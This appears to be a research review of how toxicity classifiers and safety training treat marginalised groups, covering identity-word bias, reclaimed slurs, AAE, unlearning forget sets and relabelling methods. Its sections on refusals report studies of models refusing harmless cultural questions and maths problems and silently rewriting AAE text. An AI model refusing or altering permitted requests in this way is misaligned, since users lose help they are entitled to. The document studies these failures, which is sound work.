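Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues tested whether identity words caused such errors by using matched pairs of sentences, in which a word for a marginalised group replaced one for a dominant group. They made 25,738 pairs from the templates by Dixon and colleagues and 9,190 from HateXplain. Putting in "gay" raised the score by 0.24 on average, enough to lift a sentence from 0.6 to above a cut-off of 0.8. Words for most marginalised groups scored higher than those for dominant groups, but words for Latino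 people usually scored slightly lower than "white". OpenAI's service showed the least bias in this test. The effect was generally smaller in hateful sentences, whose scores were already high.

They also read a sample of the errors, 928 false positives and 1,086 misses, after estimating how much each word contributed to the score. Neutral sentences that mention a group made up 15% to 27% of the false positives for four services, but only 6% for Perspective. Counter-speech made up 6% to 9% for every service. Reclaimed slurs made up 10% for OpenAI and none for Perspective, although 23% of Perspective's false positives were in a broader category of wrongly flagged slurs. These are shares of the errors, so they depend on what the collections contain. A service could flag every reclaimed slur and still have a share near zero if the collection held very few.

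The readers judged 13% of the posts counted as Perspective's false positives to be hateful and were unsure about another 11%. The test also counts rude posts as harmless if they aren't hateful, but Perspective is meant to flag rudeness. Perspective's 42% on HateXplain therefore probably overestimates the share of harmless text in a toxicity forget set, though these corrections are too small to explain most of the 42%.

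Implicit hate was the largest category among the misses for every service, at 19% to 28%. Pleasant words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" lowered the scores of hateful sentences. Identity words raised the scores of harmless sentences, so the services relied on vocabulary in both kinds of error.

### Reclaimed slurs, counter-speech and drag

Collections of real posts contain too few reclaimed slurs to test a classifier on them, so Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote their own test sentences for *HateCheck*. They chose what to test after interviewing 21 people at organisations that monitor online hate or support its targets. One interviewee complained that systems flag people who quote a hateful remark to condemn it. Five annotators checked each sentence, and the researchers dropped the few sentences where fewer than four agreed with the intended label, which left 3,728.

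The study tested two research classifiers and two commercial ones, Perspective and SiftNinja. The table shows the share of sentences that the commercial classifiers got right.

| Kind of sentence | Should be flagged? | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate ⟨group⟩" and similar | Yes | 99% | 8% |
| Slur used as an attack | Yes | 66% | 50% |
| Reclaimed slur | No | 28% | 19% |
| Harmless swearing | No | 98% | 100% |
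| Neutral mention of a group | No | 84% | 100% |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | No | 16% | 80% |
| Negated hate, such as "No ⟨group⟩ deserves to die" | No | 4% | 96% |

The research classifiers labeled 33% and 40% of the reclaimed slurs correctly. All four classifiers flagged reclaimed slurs at least as often as slurs used to attack someone. Perspective, for example, flagged 72% of the reclaimed uses and 66% of the attacks. The classifiers didn't tell the two uses apart, but this doesn't prove that friendly use raises the score, because the two groups of sentences may contain different slurs.

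The test has only 81 sentences with reclaimed slurs, all written for the test, so it can't show how common the error is in real posts. But it does show that a developer who uses one of these classifiers to build a forget set should expect most harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs to end up in it.

Drag performers often trade insults as a form of play, which linguists call "mock impoliteness" and which helps LGBTQ people cope with hostility. In *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) used Perspective to score the toxicity of tweets by prominent American drag queens. Perspective rated a significant number of the drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. The researchers read the tweets and found that Perspective had missed cases where a conventionally offensive word meant something else among LGBTQ people.

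The comparison partly reflects what Perspective is supposed to measure. A white nationalist can argue politely that other races are inferior, and a classifier for rudeness may correctly give that argument a low score. But if someone uses toxicity scores to build a forget set meant to stop a model from demeaning people, the set can include the drag queens' jokes and leave out the white nationalist's argument.

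### Newer classifiers in eleven languages

These classifiers are several years old, and many developers will replace them with guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether text is safe. In October 2026, Sabadin and colleagues published a test of five open systems in eleven languages. They used HateCheck and its multilingual successor, whose sentences native speakers wrote or validated. The harmless sentences all resemble hate, for instance because they contain counter-speech, negation or an identity word. The hateful sentences are implicit and contain no slurs or swear words.

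Two of the three researchers co-founded Tuteliq, a company that sells systems for detecting harmful behaviour, and the third is a senior adviser there. Their paper argues for the kind of approach the company develops, so they have an interest in showing that other systems fail. They did not test Tuteliq's own product, and they released their code and the outputs for every sentence, so others can check the results.

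The table gives the share of harmless sentences flagged, followed by the share of implicit hate missed.

| System | English | German | Arabic | Hindi in Latin script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 53% / 61% | 31% / 83% | 4% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| Toxicity classifier | 52% / 42% | 52% / 40% | 44% / 52% | 58% / 19% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 41% / 15% | 50% / 33% | 43% / 50% | 23% / 72% |
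| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 26% / 9% | 31% / 16% | 29% / 63% | 20% / 77% |
| PolyGuard | 61% / 1% | 65% / 6% | 69% / 16% | 57% / 40% |

Because the harmless sentences are deliberately difficult, these rates are much higher than they would be on ordinary text. The guard models were also at a disadvantage, since their makers trained them to judge chatbot requests under a broad safety policy. Despite the difficulty, individual annotators separated the hateful English sentences from the harmless ones with a balanced accuracy of 0.99, while the best system, PolyGuard, had an AUC of 0.87. French was an exception, where the guard models did about as well as the annotators or better. But the annotators did poorly themselves, labelling 55% of the harmless French sentences hateful.

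The keyword list flagged no Hindi text, hateful or harmless, because its Hindi words are in a different script from the text. It therefore had no false positives, and a developer who reports only how much harmless text the labeller flagged could mistake this kind of failure for fair treatment of Hindi speakers.

The toxicity classifier typically gave harmless sentences a score of 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. With one cut-off for all languages, a multilingual forget set would include a larger share of the harmless Portuguese sentences than of the harmless French ones, for reasons unrelated to their content.

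### Whose posts disappear

These tests show how classifiers treat sentences, but not whose posts platforms remove. Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021), in *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*, surveyed 909 people in the United States, asking whether a platform had taken down any of their posts or accounts in the past year for reasons they disagreed with. Conservatives, transgender people and Black people were more likely than others to say yes. Non-transgender LGBQ people and non-Black people of colour did not report removals disproportionately often.

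In a second survey, Haimson and colleagues analysed 207 answers from the three affected groups about what their removed posts had contained. Conservatives often described posts that were offensive or allegedly so, or that contained misinformation or hate speech. Black participants often described posts about racism or racial justice. Transgender participants described posts about being transgender or queer, criticism of dominant groups such as men or white people, and posts that platforms had removed as "adult" even though they followed the rules.

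Haimson and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on what participants told them. People who distrust a platform may remember more removals or disagree with more of them. The researchers, who describe themselves as politically liberal, also had to judge from these descriptions whether a post had broken the rules. Some of the removals have little to do with toxicity labels. Rules about nudity probably explain many of the "adult" cases, and participants attributed nearly a quarter of all content removals to other users acting as moderators. The survey is good evidence that people lose posts about their own identity, but only weak evidence that toxicity classifiers caused the removals.

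Lee, Gligoric and colleagues (2024), in *People who share encounters with racism are silenced online*, come closer to isolating the classifiers. They ran real posts from a neighbourhood-based social media platform through five widely used moderation algorithms, including recent language models. Both the algorithms and human users disproportionately flagged posts in which people described being targets of racism. In a follow-up experiment, merely seeing such a post removed had a negative effect on Black Americans.

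People describing racism often have to repeat what someone said, so their posts share vocabulary with abuse, as counter-speech does. A forget set built from user reports instead of classifier labels would contain many of the same accounts of racism.

### From a removed post to a changed model

If Perspective wrongly flags a sentence on a news site, it also wrongly flags that sentence when a developer uses the same version and cut-off to build a forget set for unlearning. The audit's error rates apply only if the developer's text resembles the audited text. Moderation studies can't show whether unlearning then makes the model worse.

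A wrong moderation decision affects one post. If a platform removes 50 of 1,000 harmless posts in AAE, the other 950 stay online. If a developer puts the same 50 posts in a forget set, the model may get slightly worse at handling all 1,000, as well as sentences nobody has written yet, or it may hardly change. A wrong removal silences the post's author, whereas a damaged model can fail anyone who uses it, such as a student asking about gay history.

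Whether errors spread through a model depends on how much they have in common. Take the first-order approximation for gradient ascent, in which each mislabelled text $i$ changes the loss on a harmless text $x$ in proportion to $g_x \cdot g_i$. Suppose that these products have an average of $m$ and vary around it independently with standard deviation $s$. The combined effect of $n$ mislabelled texts is then proportional to

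$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_x \cdot g_i \approx n\,m \pm s\sqrt{n}.$$

With $m = 0.1$ and $s = 1$, 25 mislabelled texts have a combined effect of 2.5 ± 5, so they could help the model or hurt it. For 2,500 texts, the effect is 250 ± 50, which is clearly harmful. Unrelated mistakes partly cancel out in unlearning, but not in moderation, where each removed post is a loss to its author. Mistakes about one kind of text add up, so the audits are most relevant to unlearning where they find the same mistake repeatedly, as they do for "gay", reclaimed slurs and counter-speech.

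Other training can limit the damage from unlearning. A model has usually been trained on far more text about gay people than a forget set contains, and training on a retain set can restore some of what unlearning removed. But extensive earlier training doesn't guarantee protection, because unlearning comes later and works directly against it. When Ilharco and colleagues applied gradient ascent to GPT-2 on toxic comments, the model lost its ability to write ordinary text. Harmless text is best protected when it is well represented in the retain set, which dialect and reclaimed slurs rarely are.

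Moderation errors are also easier to notice, at least in principle. A person whose post disappears can complain or appeal, and other people can read the post and judge whether it should have been removed. Someone who gets a vague answer from an unlearned model can't tell whether unlearning caused it, whether it is a refusal for some other reason, or whether the model never learned the answer.

This contrast is weaker in practice. *(In)visible moderation* (Thach, Mayworm and colleagues, 2022) reports that the processes behind removals and suspensions are largely invisible to users. Haimson and colleagues cite reports that platforms often give vague reasons or none, and that appeals systematically fail. Some platforms also hide posts without telling the author. The Brennan Center for Justice's *Double Standards in Social Media Content Moderation* adds that almost everything outsiders know about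 moderation comes from what the companies chose to share. A developer who keeps the forget set could provide a better record than most platforms do, because anyone with access could read every text the model was trained to forget, but the record helps only if someone outside the company can see it.

### The cost of moderating less

A common reply to this evidence is that weaker moderation would harm the same groups, because they receive so much of the abuse. In *The Impacts of Social Media Use and Online Racial Discrimination* (2022), a survey of Americans, Black participants reported more online racial discrimination than any other group studied, both against themselves and against others. Sabadin and colleagues point to worse consequences abroad. A human-rights assessment commissioned by Facebook concluded that the company had done too little to stop people from using its platform to incite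 violence in Myanmar. Amnesty International reported that Meta's systems failed to detect and respond properly to content targeting Tigrayans during the war in northern Ethiopia.

The HateCheck results show that a lenient classifier can miss most explicit hatred. SiftNinja flagged none of the neutral sentences about minority groups, but it also failed to flag 92% of the sentences like "I hate ⟨group⟩". Perspective wrongly flagged 16% of the neutral sentences but caught nearly all the explicit hatred. Someone who receives a lot of abuse might reasonably prefer Perspective.

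The reply is a good argument against simply raising the cut-off, but a poor defence of the current error rates, because a better classifier can reduce both kinds of error. The larger Qwen3Guard model flagged fewer harmless sentences than the smaller one and also missed less hate in nine of the eleven languages. In the other two, Arabic and romanised Hindi, it flagged fewer harmless sentences but missed more hate, which is the trade-off the reply describes.

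For unlearning, the reply applies only to abuse that a model writes. Removing a hateful post protects its target from another person, but changing a model's weights does nothing about posts that people write themselves. Unlearning can still have a benefit. In the study by Welbl and colleagues, human raters found less abuse in the filtered model's responses to AAE prompts. The size of the benefit depends on how often the model would otherwise have produced abuse, and if it would rarely have done so, there is little benefit to offset the damage.

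A developer can also leave an unclear text out of the forget set and have people who know the group's usage decide whether it belongs in the retain set. This takes time, but no one else is exposed to the text while they decide. A moderator lacks this option and has to leave each post up or act on it, even when its meaning is unclear.

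## How well current models discuss and serve marginalized groups

A language model can be good at discussing a group and bad at understanding how its members write, or the reverse. It helps to separate four abilities:

- Discussing the group, for instance by answering a question about gay history.
- Understanding the group's language, such as a homework question in AAE.
- Producing that language when a user wants it.
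- Recognising abuse of the group, which models did worse after strict filtering in the experiments by Longpre and colleagues.

Recent studies cover the first three. They mostly tested models from 2024 and 2025 that had gone through many kinds of training, so a weakness in one of them isn't by itself evidence that toxicity labels did damage.

### Questions that models refuse

Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, asked 26 models 864 survey questions about values and compared the answers with those of people in 16 Middle Eastern and North African countries. Twenty-nine questions covered topics that safety training often targets. Safety-trained models refused these 23.9% of the time, compared with 12.4% for harmless questions, such as how important family is.

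| Topic | Questions | Refused | Accuracy when answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGBTQ+ | 3 | 42% | 0.58 |
| Domestic violence | 3 | 27% | 0.84 |
| Gender equality | 8 | 22% | 0.58 |
| Religious tolerance | 6 | 21% | 0.67 |
| Social stigma | 2 | 12% | 0.48 |
| Racial and ethnic tolerance | 3 | 7% | 0.69 |
| Other | 4 | 35% | 0.79 |

Accuracy is 1 minus the distance between the model's answer and the country's average answer, where distance is measured as a fraction of the scale's range. If people average 2 on a scale from 1 to 4 and the model answers 3, the model scores 0.67.

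LGBTQ+ questions had the highest refusal rate, 42%, but there were only three of them, and the prompts told the model to imagine being a particular nationality, such as Libyan. One survey question asks whether homosexuality is justifiable, from 1 (never) to 10 (always), and the Libyan average was 1.1. To answer accurately, the model has to state in the first person that homosexuality is never justifiable. Refusing to do that is different from refusing to talk about gay people, so the 42% is weak evidence of how models handle ordinary questions, such as how to come out to a parent. One version of the OLMo model refused to answer as a Libyan but answered 1 when asked how an average Libyan would respond.

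Zahraei and colleagues conclude that safety training mostly suppresses what models know about such attitudes and erases little of it. When a model refused, they read the probability it gave to each possible answer at that moment. The answers implied by these probabilities scored 0.718, compared with 0.690 for answers given openly. This small difference disappeared on a wider set of 222 sensitive questions. Their stronger evidence comes from changing the activations along a "refusal direction", which let them move the refusal rate anywhere from 0% to 100%. With refusal switched off, the model gave the answer it had already encoded.

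The case for suppression is weaker on LGBTQ+ topics. The paper calls the answers there reasonably accurate and treats this as a sign of suppressed knowledge. But they scored 0.58, the same as the answers on gender equality, which the paper calls bad.

Refusals increased with each stage of training after the first. The largest OLMo model refused 9% of sensitive questions after training on example answers, 19% after direct preference optimization and 36% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The answers it did give were no less accurate at later stages. GPT-5 refused sensitive questions slightly less often than harmless ones, so safety training doesn't have to make a model refuse sensitive questions more often.

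Counting refusals misses answers that have become less useful. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) used harmless prompts that sound risky to compare four models with versions whose refusal direction had been removed. A language model judged which answer was more helpful. On two of the three prompt sets, refusals explained little of the difference in helpfulness between languages. When both versions answered, the judge usually based its preference on how practical the answers were or how much they covered. A model could therefore answer every question about a group and still have become less informative, though Yoon and colleagues compared languages, not social groups.

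### How harmless wording comes to trigger refusal

Safety training commonly pairs harmful requests with refusals, but the model can also learn to refuse harmless phrases that appear in those requests. For example, a request for help making a fake testimonial video also contains "can you help me" and "create a video". *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) calls such harmless cues "refusal triggers".

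They trained models to lower the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \sum_{x_h} \ell(x_h, \text{refusal}) + (1-\alpha)\sum_{x_b} \ell(x_b, \text{answer}),$$

where $x_h$ are harmful requests, $x_b$ are harmless ones, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. They then had GPT-4o remove only the harm from the harmful training requests. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally. GPT-4o also paraphrased the cleaned requests in three steps, each further from the original. The table shows how often a version of Llama 3 refused them.

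| Harmless request | Before training | Trained on refusals only ($\alpha = 1$) | Harmless requests added ($\alpha = 0.2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original with the harm removed | 4% | 100% | 71% |
| Close paraphrase | 3% | 100% | 71% |
| Looser paraphrase | 3% | 100% | 64% |
| Loosest paraphrase | 2% | 96% | 45% |

When the training data included harmless requests, models refused less often as a request's wording moved further from the harmful examples. Xue and colleagues also found that, in a model's internal activations, the harmless requests it refused were closer to the triggers than the ones it answered.

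They didn't test identity words, but the loss formula gives an idea of what to expect. Suppose that $n_h$ harmful and $n_b$ harmless training requests mention gay people. A model that reacted only to the word "gay" would minimise its loss by refusing with probability

$$\frac{\alpha\, n_h}{\alpha\, n_h + (1-\alpha)\, n_b}.$$

With 95 harmful requests, 5 harmless ones and $\alpha = 0.2$, this is 83%. This is the same sampling bias as in Jigsaw's early classifiers. Real models read the whole request, so they can do better if they are trained on enough harmless examples that resemble the harmful ones.

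The choice of harmless examples greatly affected how often the model refused harmless requests. After training with about 22,000 general instructions as the harmless part, the Llama model refused 96% of a set of school mathematics problems, up from none before. With 248 harmless requests made from the harmful ones, it refused 1%. The smaller set gave slightly weaker protection, since the model complied with 8% of the requests in one harmful set instead of 1%. The refusals of mathematics problems show that this mechanism isn't specific to marginalized groups. Harmless requests about these groups are at risk of refusal to the extent that safety data mentions the groups mainly in harmful requests.

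### Understanding dialect

*Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* tested seven models on multiple-choice questions in standard English and in African American English (AAE). All seven did worse in AAE, by an average of about 11 percentage points in social science, 10 in the humanities, 7 in science and mathematics, and 4 in logic puzzles. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy across all the exam subjects was 82.5% in standard English and 71.8% in AAE.

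A language model had rewritten the questions, and some of the rewrites are odd. "Which of the following statements about a remote procedure call is true?" became "Which one 'bout remote procedure call hold weight?" When the researchers translated a sample of the questions back, 6.3% had changed in meaning. If GPT-4 Turbo could only guess among four options on the questions with changed meanings, its accuracy would drop by about 3.6 points, a third of its gap. So most of the gap probably isn't due to changed meanings, though unnatural phrasing may account for some of the rest.

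Prompting recovered some of the missing accuracy without any training. Telling GPT-4 Turbo to act as an experienced teacher and respect different varieties of English raised its accuracy in AAE to 78.8% and cut the gap by more than half. The model evidently understood more AAE than its first answers showed. *The Dialect Tax* (2026), which traces dialect gaps through the stages of building a model, also finds that models recognise matched texts in two dialects as equivalent in meaning.

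A model can recognise that two texts mean the same thing and still treat them differently. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* had six open-weight models label tweets as positive, negative or neutral, once in the original AAE and once in standard English. The two labels differed for 15% to 53% of the pairs, depending on the model. The two worst models, Llama 3.1 70B and a version of DeepSeek-R1, also often changed their label between two AAE versions of the same tweet, so dialect doesn't explain all of their inconsistency. When a model gave both AAE versions the same label, it still labelled the standard English version differently 13% to 48% of the time.

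### Producing dialect

Five of the same six models preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room" after "But I ain't doing no dishes". The preference for standard English after AAE held for all six when the researchers measured perplexity, but was less uniform when they asked the models to choose between two continuations. Phi-4 chose standard English 60% of the time, while Gemma 3 chose AAE 63% of the time. But Gemma 3 chose AAE only 43% of the time on a separate set of 2,000 pairs, so it may not be a real exception.

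Some of the lower perplexity on standard English could be due to authorship rather than dialect. People wrote the AAE tweets, but Gemini wrote the standard English versions, and language models tend to assign lower perplexity to machine-written text.

The models could write more AAE than they did by default. The researchers computed the average difference between a model's activations for AAE and for standard English, then added it to the activations as the model ran, leaving the weights unchanged. The models then chose the AAE continuation 18 to 24 percentage points more often. Three AAE speakers on the research team compared continuations without knowing which came from the adjusted model. They judged the adjusted model's continuations to match the dialect better in 73% of cases and worse in 10%.

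Similarly, *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) found that being able to detect the dialect did not reliably lead a model to use it. The study tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini on 100 excerpts from recorded conversations, asking them to identify five grammatical features of the dialect and write the next turn.

Models use AAE grammar differently from its speakers, even when asked for AAE. Dunlap and McCoy (2026), in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, asked three models for tweets in AAE and compared them with real ones. The habitual "be" of "he be working" appeared in 44 of every 10,000 sentences by people, compared with 36 by Gemma 2 and 4 by Llama 3. The models also wrote imaginary interviews with Black Americans. These often described absent fathers, gangs, and escape through basketball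 or the army, though some expressed pride in Black history and language. The interviews are weaker evidence about grammar because the prompt specified an African American speaker but didn't ask for AAE.

One possible cause is the **reward model**, which scores replies to train a language model to prefer some over others. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply. When the text was translated into AAE, the models picked the better reply 4 percentage points less often on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. Given a prompt in AAE, all 17 scored replies in standard English above the same replies in AAE. A language model trained with these scores would learn to answer AAE in standard English.

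These results depend on rules that automatically translate standard English into AAE. In one supposedly AAE reply, the assistant asks the user to "uploat" some test results, and a lower score for that may be justified. On 2,365 texts for which people had written or checked both versions, six reward models scored standard English significantly higher, nine scored AAE higher and two showed no clear preference. Most of these texts were tweets, which reward models don't normally score, so this doesn't settle the question either. *The Dialect Tax* also reports that preferences vary by model and task, with higher scores for single AAE words but lower scores for some longer AAE texts.

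### When less dialect is no loss

Many AAE speakers don't want a chatbot to address them in AAE. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) asked 104 Black Americans which variety a model should use in seven situations. In most situations, the most common answer was either standard English or an option to switch between the two. Participants preferred standard English for finishing emails. They were more open to AAE in text messages, and also more willing to let the model match their variety automatically there. Mire and colleagues cite another study in which AAE speakers found a chatbot that used AAE less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English.

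Poor imitation doesn't fully explain these preferences. Sandoval and colleagues also had 228 Black Americans judge continuations of real interviews and tweets without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. When models were given a few examples of real AAE, the judges found their continuations about as authentic as the human ones. On a scale from −2 to 2, GPT-4o mini's interview continuations scored 1.18 for containing AAE features, compared with 0.18 for the originals. But using more AAE features isn't necessarily better. The judges slightly agreed that Llama 3's tweet continuations sounded like mockery, but didn't think the originals did.

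Survey respondents' preferences varied by situation, so a developer can't treat a drop in AAE output as a loss without knowing what the model was doing. Replying to an AAE speaker in standard English is often acceptable. Changing the speaker's own words is harder to defend, and *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites research in which Black users found such corrections hurtful. A model that can only write standard English is also less useful to someone who asks for help finishing a text message in AAE. Even when a model replies in standard English, it has to understand AAE well enough to answer the user's question.

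### What toxicity labels can explain

Even before detoxification, GPT-2 and the unfiltered model of Welbl and colleagues were worse at predicting AAE than standard English. One likely reason is a shortage of AAE training text. *Data Caricatures* (2025) found that AAE is often underrepresented and misrepresented in open collections of training text.

Toxicity filters may have contributed to the shortage, but developers also use other filters. *Data Caricatures* tests 16 language, toxicity and quality filters, because any of them could affect how much AAE remains in the data. For example, a language filter could misclassify an AAE sentence as non-English and discard it, even if no toxicity filter had flagged it.

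*The Dialect Tax* finds dialect gaps at every stage it examines, starting with the step that splits text into tokens. Splitting text into single characters didn't remove the gaps. The paper also finds that, during training, two versions of one text in different dialects pushed a model's weights in more divergent directions than two unrelated texts in standard English did. A model may therefore learn less about AAE from standard English than their shared meaning would suggest. This also supports the worry that a retain set of encyclopedia articles gives dialect little protection during unlearning.

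To find out whether a training step caused a gap, researchers need results in both varieties before and after it. If $S$ is a model's accuracy in standard English and $A$ its accuracy in AAE, the step changed the gap by

$$(S_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{after}}) - (S_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{before}}).$$

*Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* reports that Llama 3.1 8B answered 47.8% of questions in African American English (AAE) correctly with its safeguards and 47.3% without them, so the safeguards apparently had little effect on its accuracy in AAE. The uncensored version gave simpler explanations, which the paper takes as a sign of a larger difference in style between the dialects. But without that version's results in standard English, we can't tell whether the gap between dialects changed in either accuracy or style. Removing safeguards also leaves the effects of any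 earlier filtering in place.

The table shows how far each study can connect its findings to toxicity labels.

| Study | What it compared | What it can attribute to toxicity labels |
|---|---|---|
| Zahraei and colleagues | Models at successive training stages | Nothing directly, though it links refusals to safety training |
| Xue and colleagues | Models before and after training on refusals | Nothing directly, but a similar mechanism could spread labels to harmless words |
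| *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* | Seven finished models, and one without safeguards | Nothing, since the gap could come from any stage |
| *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* | Finished models on paired tweets | Nothing |
| Dunlap and McCoy | Finished models and human speakers | Nothing |
| Mire and colleagues | Reward models on paired replies | Nothing directly, though people who misread AAE as rude could also influence preference data |
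| *Data Caricatures* | Filters applied to AAE text | Which texts a toxicity filter would remove, but not what a model loses as a result |

Yoon and colleagues come closest to the missing comparison, but they compared languages rather than marginalized groups. They trained two copies of a small Qwen3 model on the same 60,000 multilingual examples, then trained one on 20,000 more ordinary examples and the other on 20,000 examples of safety training in English. Any difference in helpfulness between the copies must come from those last 20,000 examples. The judge preferred the copy without safety training for 58% of the English prompts, but for only 42% of the prompts in other languages.

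In this experiment, English speakers lost the most. In three larger models from other families or generations, speakers of most other languages lost more than English speakers. Which group loses more from safety training therefore varies by model, so researchers can't infer the effect on AAE speakers from these languages. Yoon and colleagues name AAE as a possible extension of their work.

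## Reducing the damage and testing the result

Correcting the labels comes first, because every later step uses them. It also seems to work better than training a classifier on wrong labels and trying to remove the bias afterwards.

### Relabelling

Zhou and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, using 86,000 tweets from Founta and colleagues' dataset. One debiasing method trained the classifier to rely less on dialect. Others trained it on only a selected third of the tweets, and the best of these used the tweets whose labels an earlier classifier had learned least confidently.

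To relabel AAE tweets, they had GPT-3 rewrite them in standard English. They changed a tweet's label from toxic to harmless if a classifier judged the rewritten version harmless, which changed 954 of the 8,260 toxic labels on AAE tweets. The table shows how often the resulting classifiers flagged harmless AAE tweets, and how often they flagged tweets by people who had stated their race.

| Training | Harmless AAE tweets | Black authors' tweets | White authors' tweets | Ratio between authors |
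|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% | 1.74 |
| Less reliance on dialect | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% | 1.67 |
| Hardest third of the tweets | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% | 1.84 |
| Relabelled tweets | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% | 1.53 |

Selecting the hardest tweets helped almost as much on the AAE tweets as relabelling did, but it slightly widened the ratio between Black and white authors. Relabelling did best on both measures, and its F1 score was only slightly lower than the original classifier's, at 91.6 compared with 92.3. Part of that loss may not be real, because the test labels contain the same mistakes as the training labels.

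Zhou and colleagues warn against using their automatic method in practice. Three of them checked 50 of the changed labels and agreed with 84% on average. At that rate, about 150 of the 954 changes were wrong, and in unlearning, each wrong change would move a real insult into the retain set. The researchers recommend human-written pairs and annotators who speak AAE.

People need to reread only the comments most likely to be mislabeled. In the earlier example of 100,000 comments in two dialects, the classifier flagged 780 in the minority dialect. If three people read each of these, they would make 2,340 judgments, which would take 39 hours at a minute each.

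Recruiting the right readers takes care. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, had native speakers label 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic for sexism. In a first pilot, they selected annotators by country of residence alone, and some gave markedly different answers from the rest. They then also required a matching nationality and country of birth. No such filter exists for AAE, so a developer would have to test knowledge of the dialect directly.

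### Predicting each annotator's vote

Relabelling still ends in one label per comment, even if the readers disagree. Jury learning, which Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, developed for toxicity, instead predicts how each annotator would rate a new comment. The developer chooses the make-up of a jury, for example six women and six men, and the system works in four steps:

1. It predicts each annotator's rating, from 0 (not toxic) to 4, using the comment's text, the annotator's earlier ratings and the groups they belong to.
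2. It draws 100 juries with the chosen make-up from the pool of annotators.
3. It averages the predicted ratings within each jury.
4. It takes the median of the 100 averages, and the comment counts as toxic if this is at least 1.

The jury's make-up can decide whether a comment is labeled toxic. Suppose AAE speakers would rate a comment 0.4 on average and other annotators would rate it 1.8. A jury with six of each averages 1.1, so the comment is labeled toxic. A jury with eight AAE speakers and four others averages 0.87, so the comment is labeled harmless.

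Gordon and colleagues trained the system on 107,620 comments with five ratings each. Its predictions were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier that makes one prediction for everyone. The error fell most for Black annotators, from 1.12 to 0.65. The researchers then asked moderators of online communities to compose juries. The share of non-white members in the 16 usable juries was 2.9 times the share among the original annotators, and these juries reversed about 14% of the ordinary classifier's decisions. Six of the moderators expected their juries to call more comments toxic, so a more diverse jury won't necessarily shrink the forget set.

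Predicted votes are least reliable for the people whom majority voting already overrules. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 prediction methods on 46 datasets and found that predictions were worse for annotators who disagreed more with others. Each additional standard deviation of disagreement raised the squared error by 2.5% of the squared rating range, or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 4. The number of ratings an annotator had given made no clear difference, so collecting more from each dissenter may not help. The study didn't test jury learning itself, and some dissenters may rate carelessly, which no method could predict.

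A simpler option is to train a classifier on the share of votes, so that two toxic votes out of three become a target of 0.67. Bazaid and Zubiaga found that this brought predictions closer to the annotators' votes on contested comments but took them further away on unanimous ones. Neither this method nor predicting individual annotators reliably identified which comments were contested. Developers therefore can't rely on predicted votes to choose which comments people should read, and should select them by type instead, such as flagged comments in African American English.

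### Whose votes should count

Even with better predictions, someone still has to decide who should sit on the jury. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of methods for modelling disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) note that most fairness evaluations in the field describe differences between groups without defining what would be fair. The moderators in Gordon and colleagues' study mostly wanted diverse juries, and several gave more seats to people with relevant experience or to groups that the comments targeted.

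Raters may disagree about what a text means or about what a model should be allowed to write, and it helps to separate the two. Whether "I saw his ass yesterday" is hostile depends on what AAE speakers mean by it, so their votes should outweigh those of people who don't know the usage. But no group of raters is more expert on whether a chatbot may write a crude joke about a politician, because that is a question of policy. Many cases involve both kinds of disagreement. For example, the targets of a stereotype may recognise it sooner than others, and they also have more to lose if the model repeats it.

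Giving a group more votes can also cause problems. Members of a group disagree with each other, and a developer who wants a particular result can choose a jury that will produce it. Gordon and colleagues also warn that companies could hide behind a jury to avoid responsibility, and that a leak of annotators' data could expose private facts such as their sexual orientation. They recommend publishing the jury's make-up, which would reveal choices that are easy to miss in an ordinary dataset. For instance, each panel in Bazaid and Zubiaga's study had two men and one woman, so the men could outvote the woman on whether a comment was sexist towards women.

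Having annotators discuss a split vote can show which kind of disagreement it reflects. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) describes annotators of hate speech explaining their interpretations to each other, which revealed differences that the labels alone had not shown. Discussing a whole forget set would take too long, but a developer could have readers discuss the kinds of comment that split them most often.

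### Building a protective retain set

The harmless comments that the readers find should move from the forget set to the retain set. If they are only removed from the forget set, unlearning real abuse with similar wording can still damage the model's handling of that wording. The retain set also needs at least three kinds of text that encyclopedia articles rarely contain: ordinary conversation in AAE and other affected dialects, people talking about their own identities, and counter-speech.

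Some evidence suggests that small amounts of data help. In Kim and colleagues' filter, 1% of dialect prompts was nearly enough, and Xue and colleagues needed only 248 closely matched requests. Neither study involved toxicity unlearning, so these numbers are starting points for testing.

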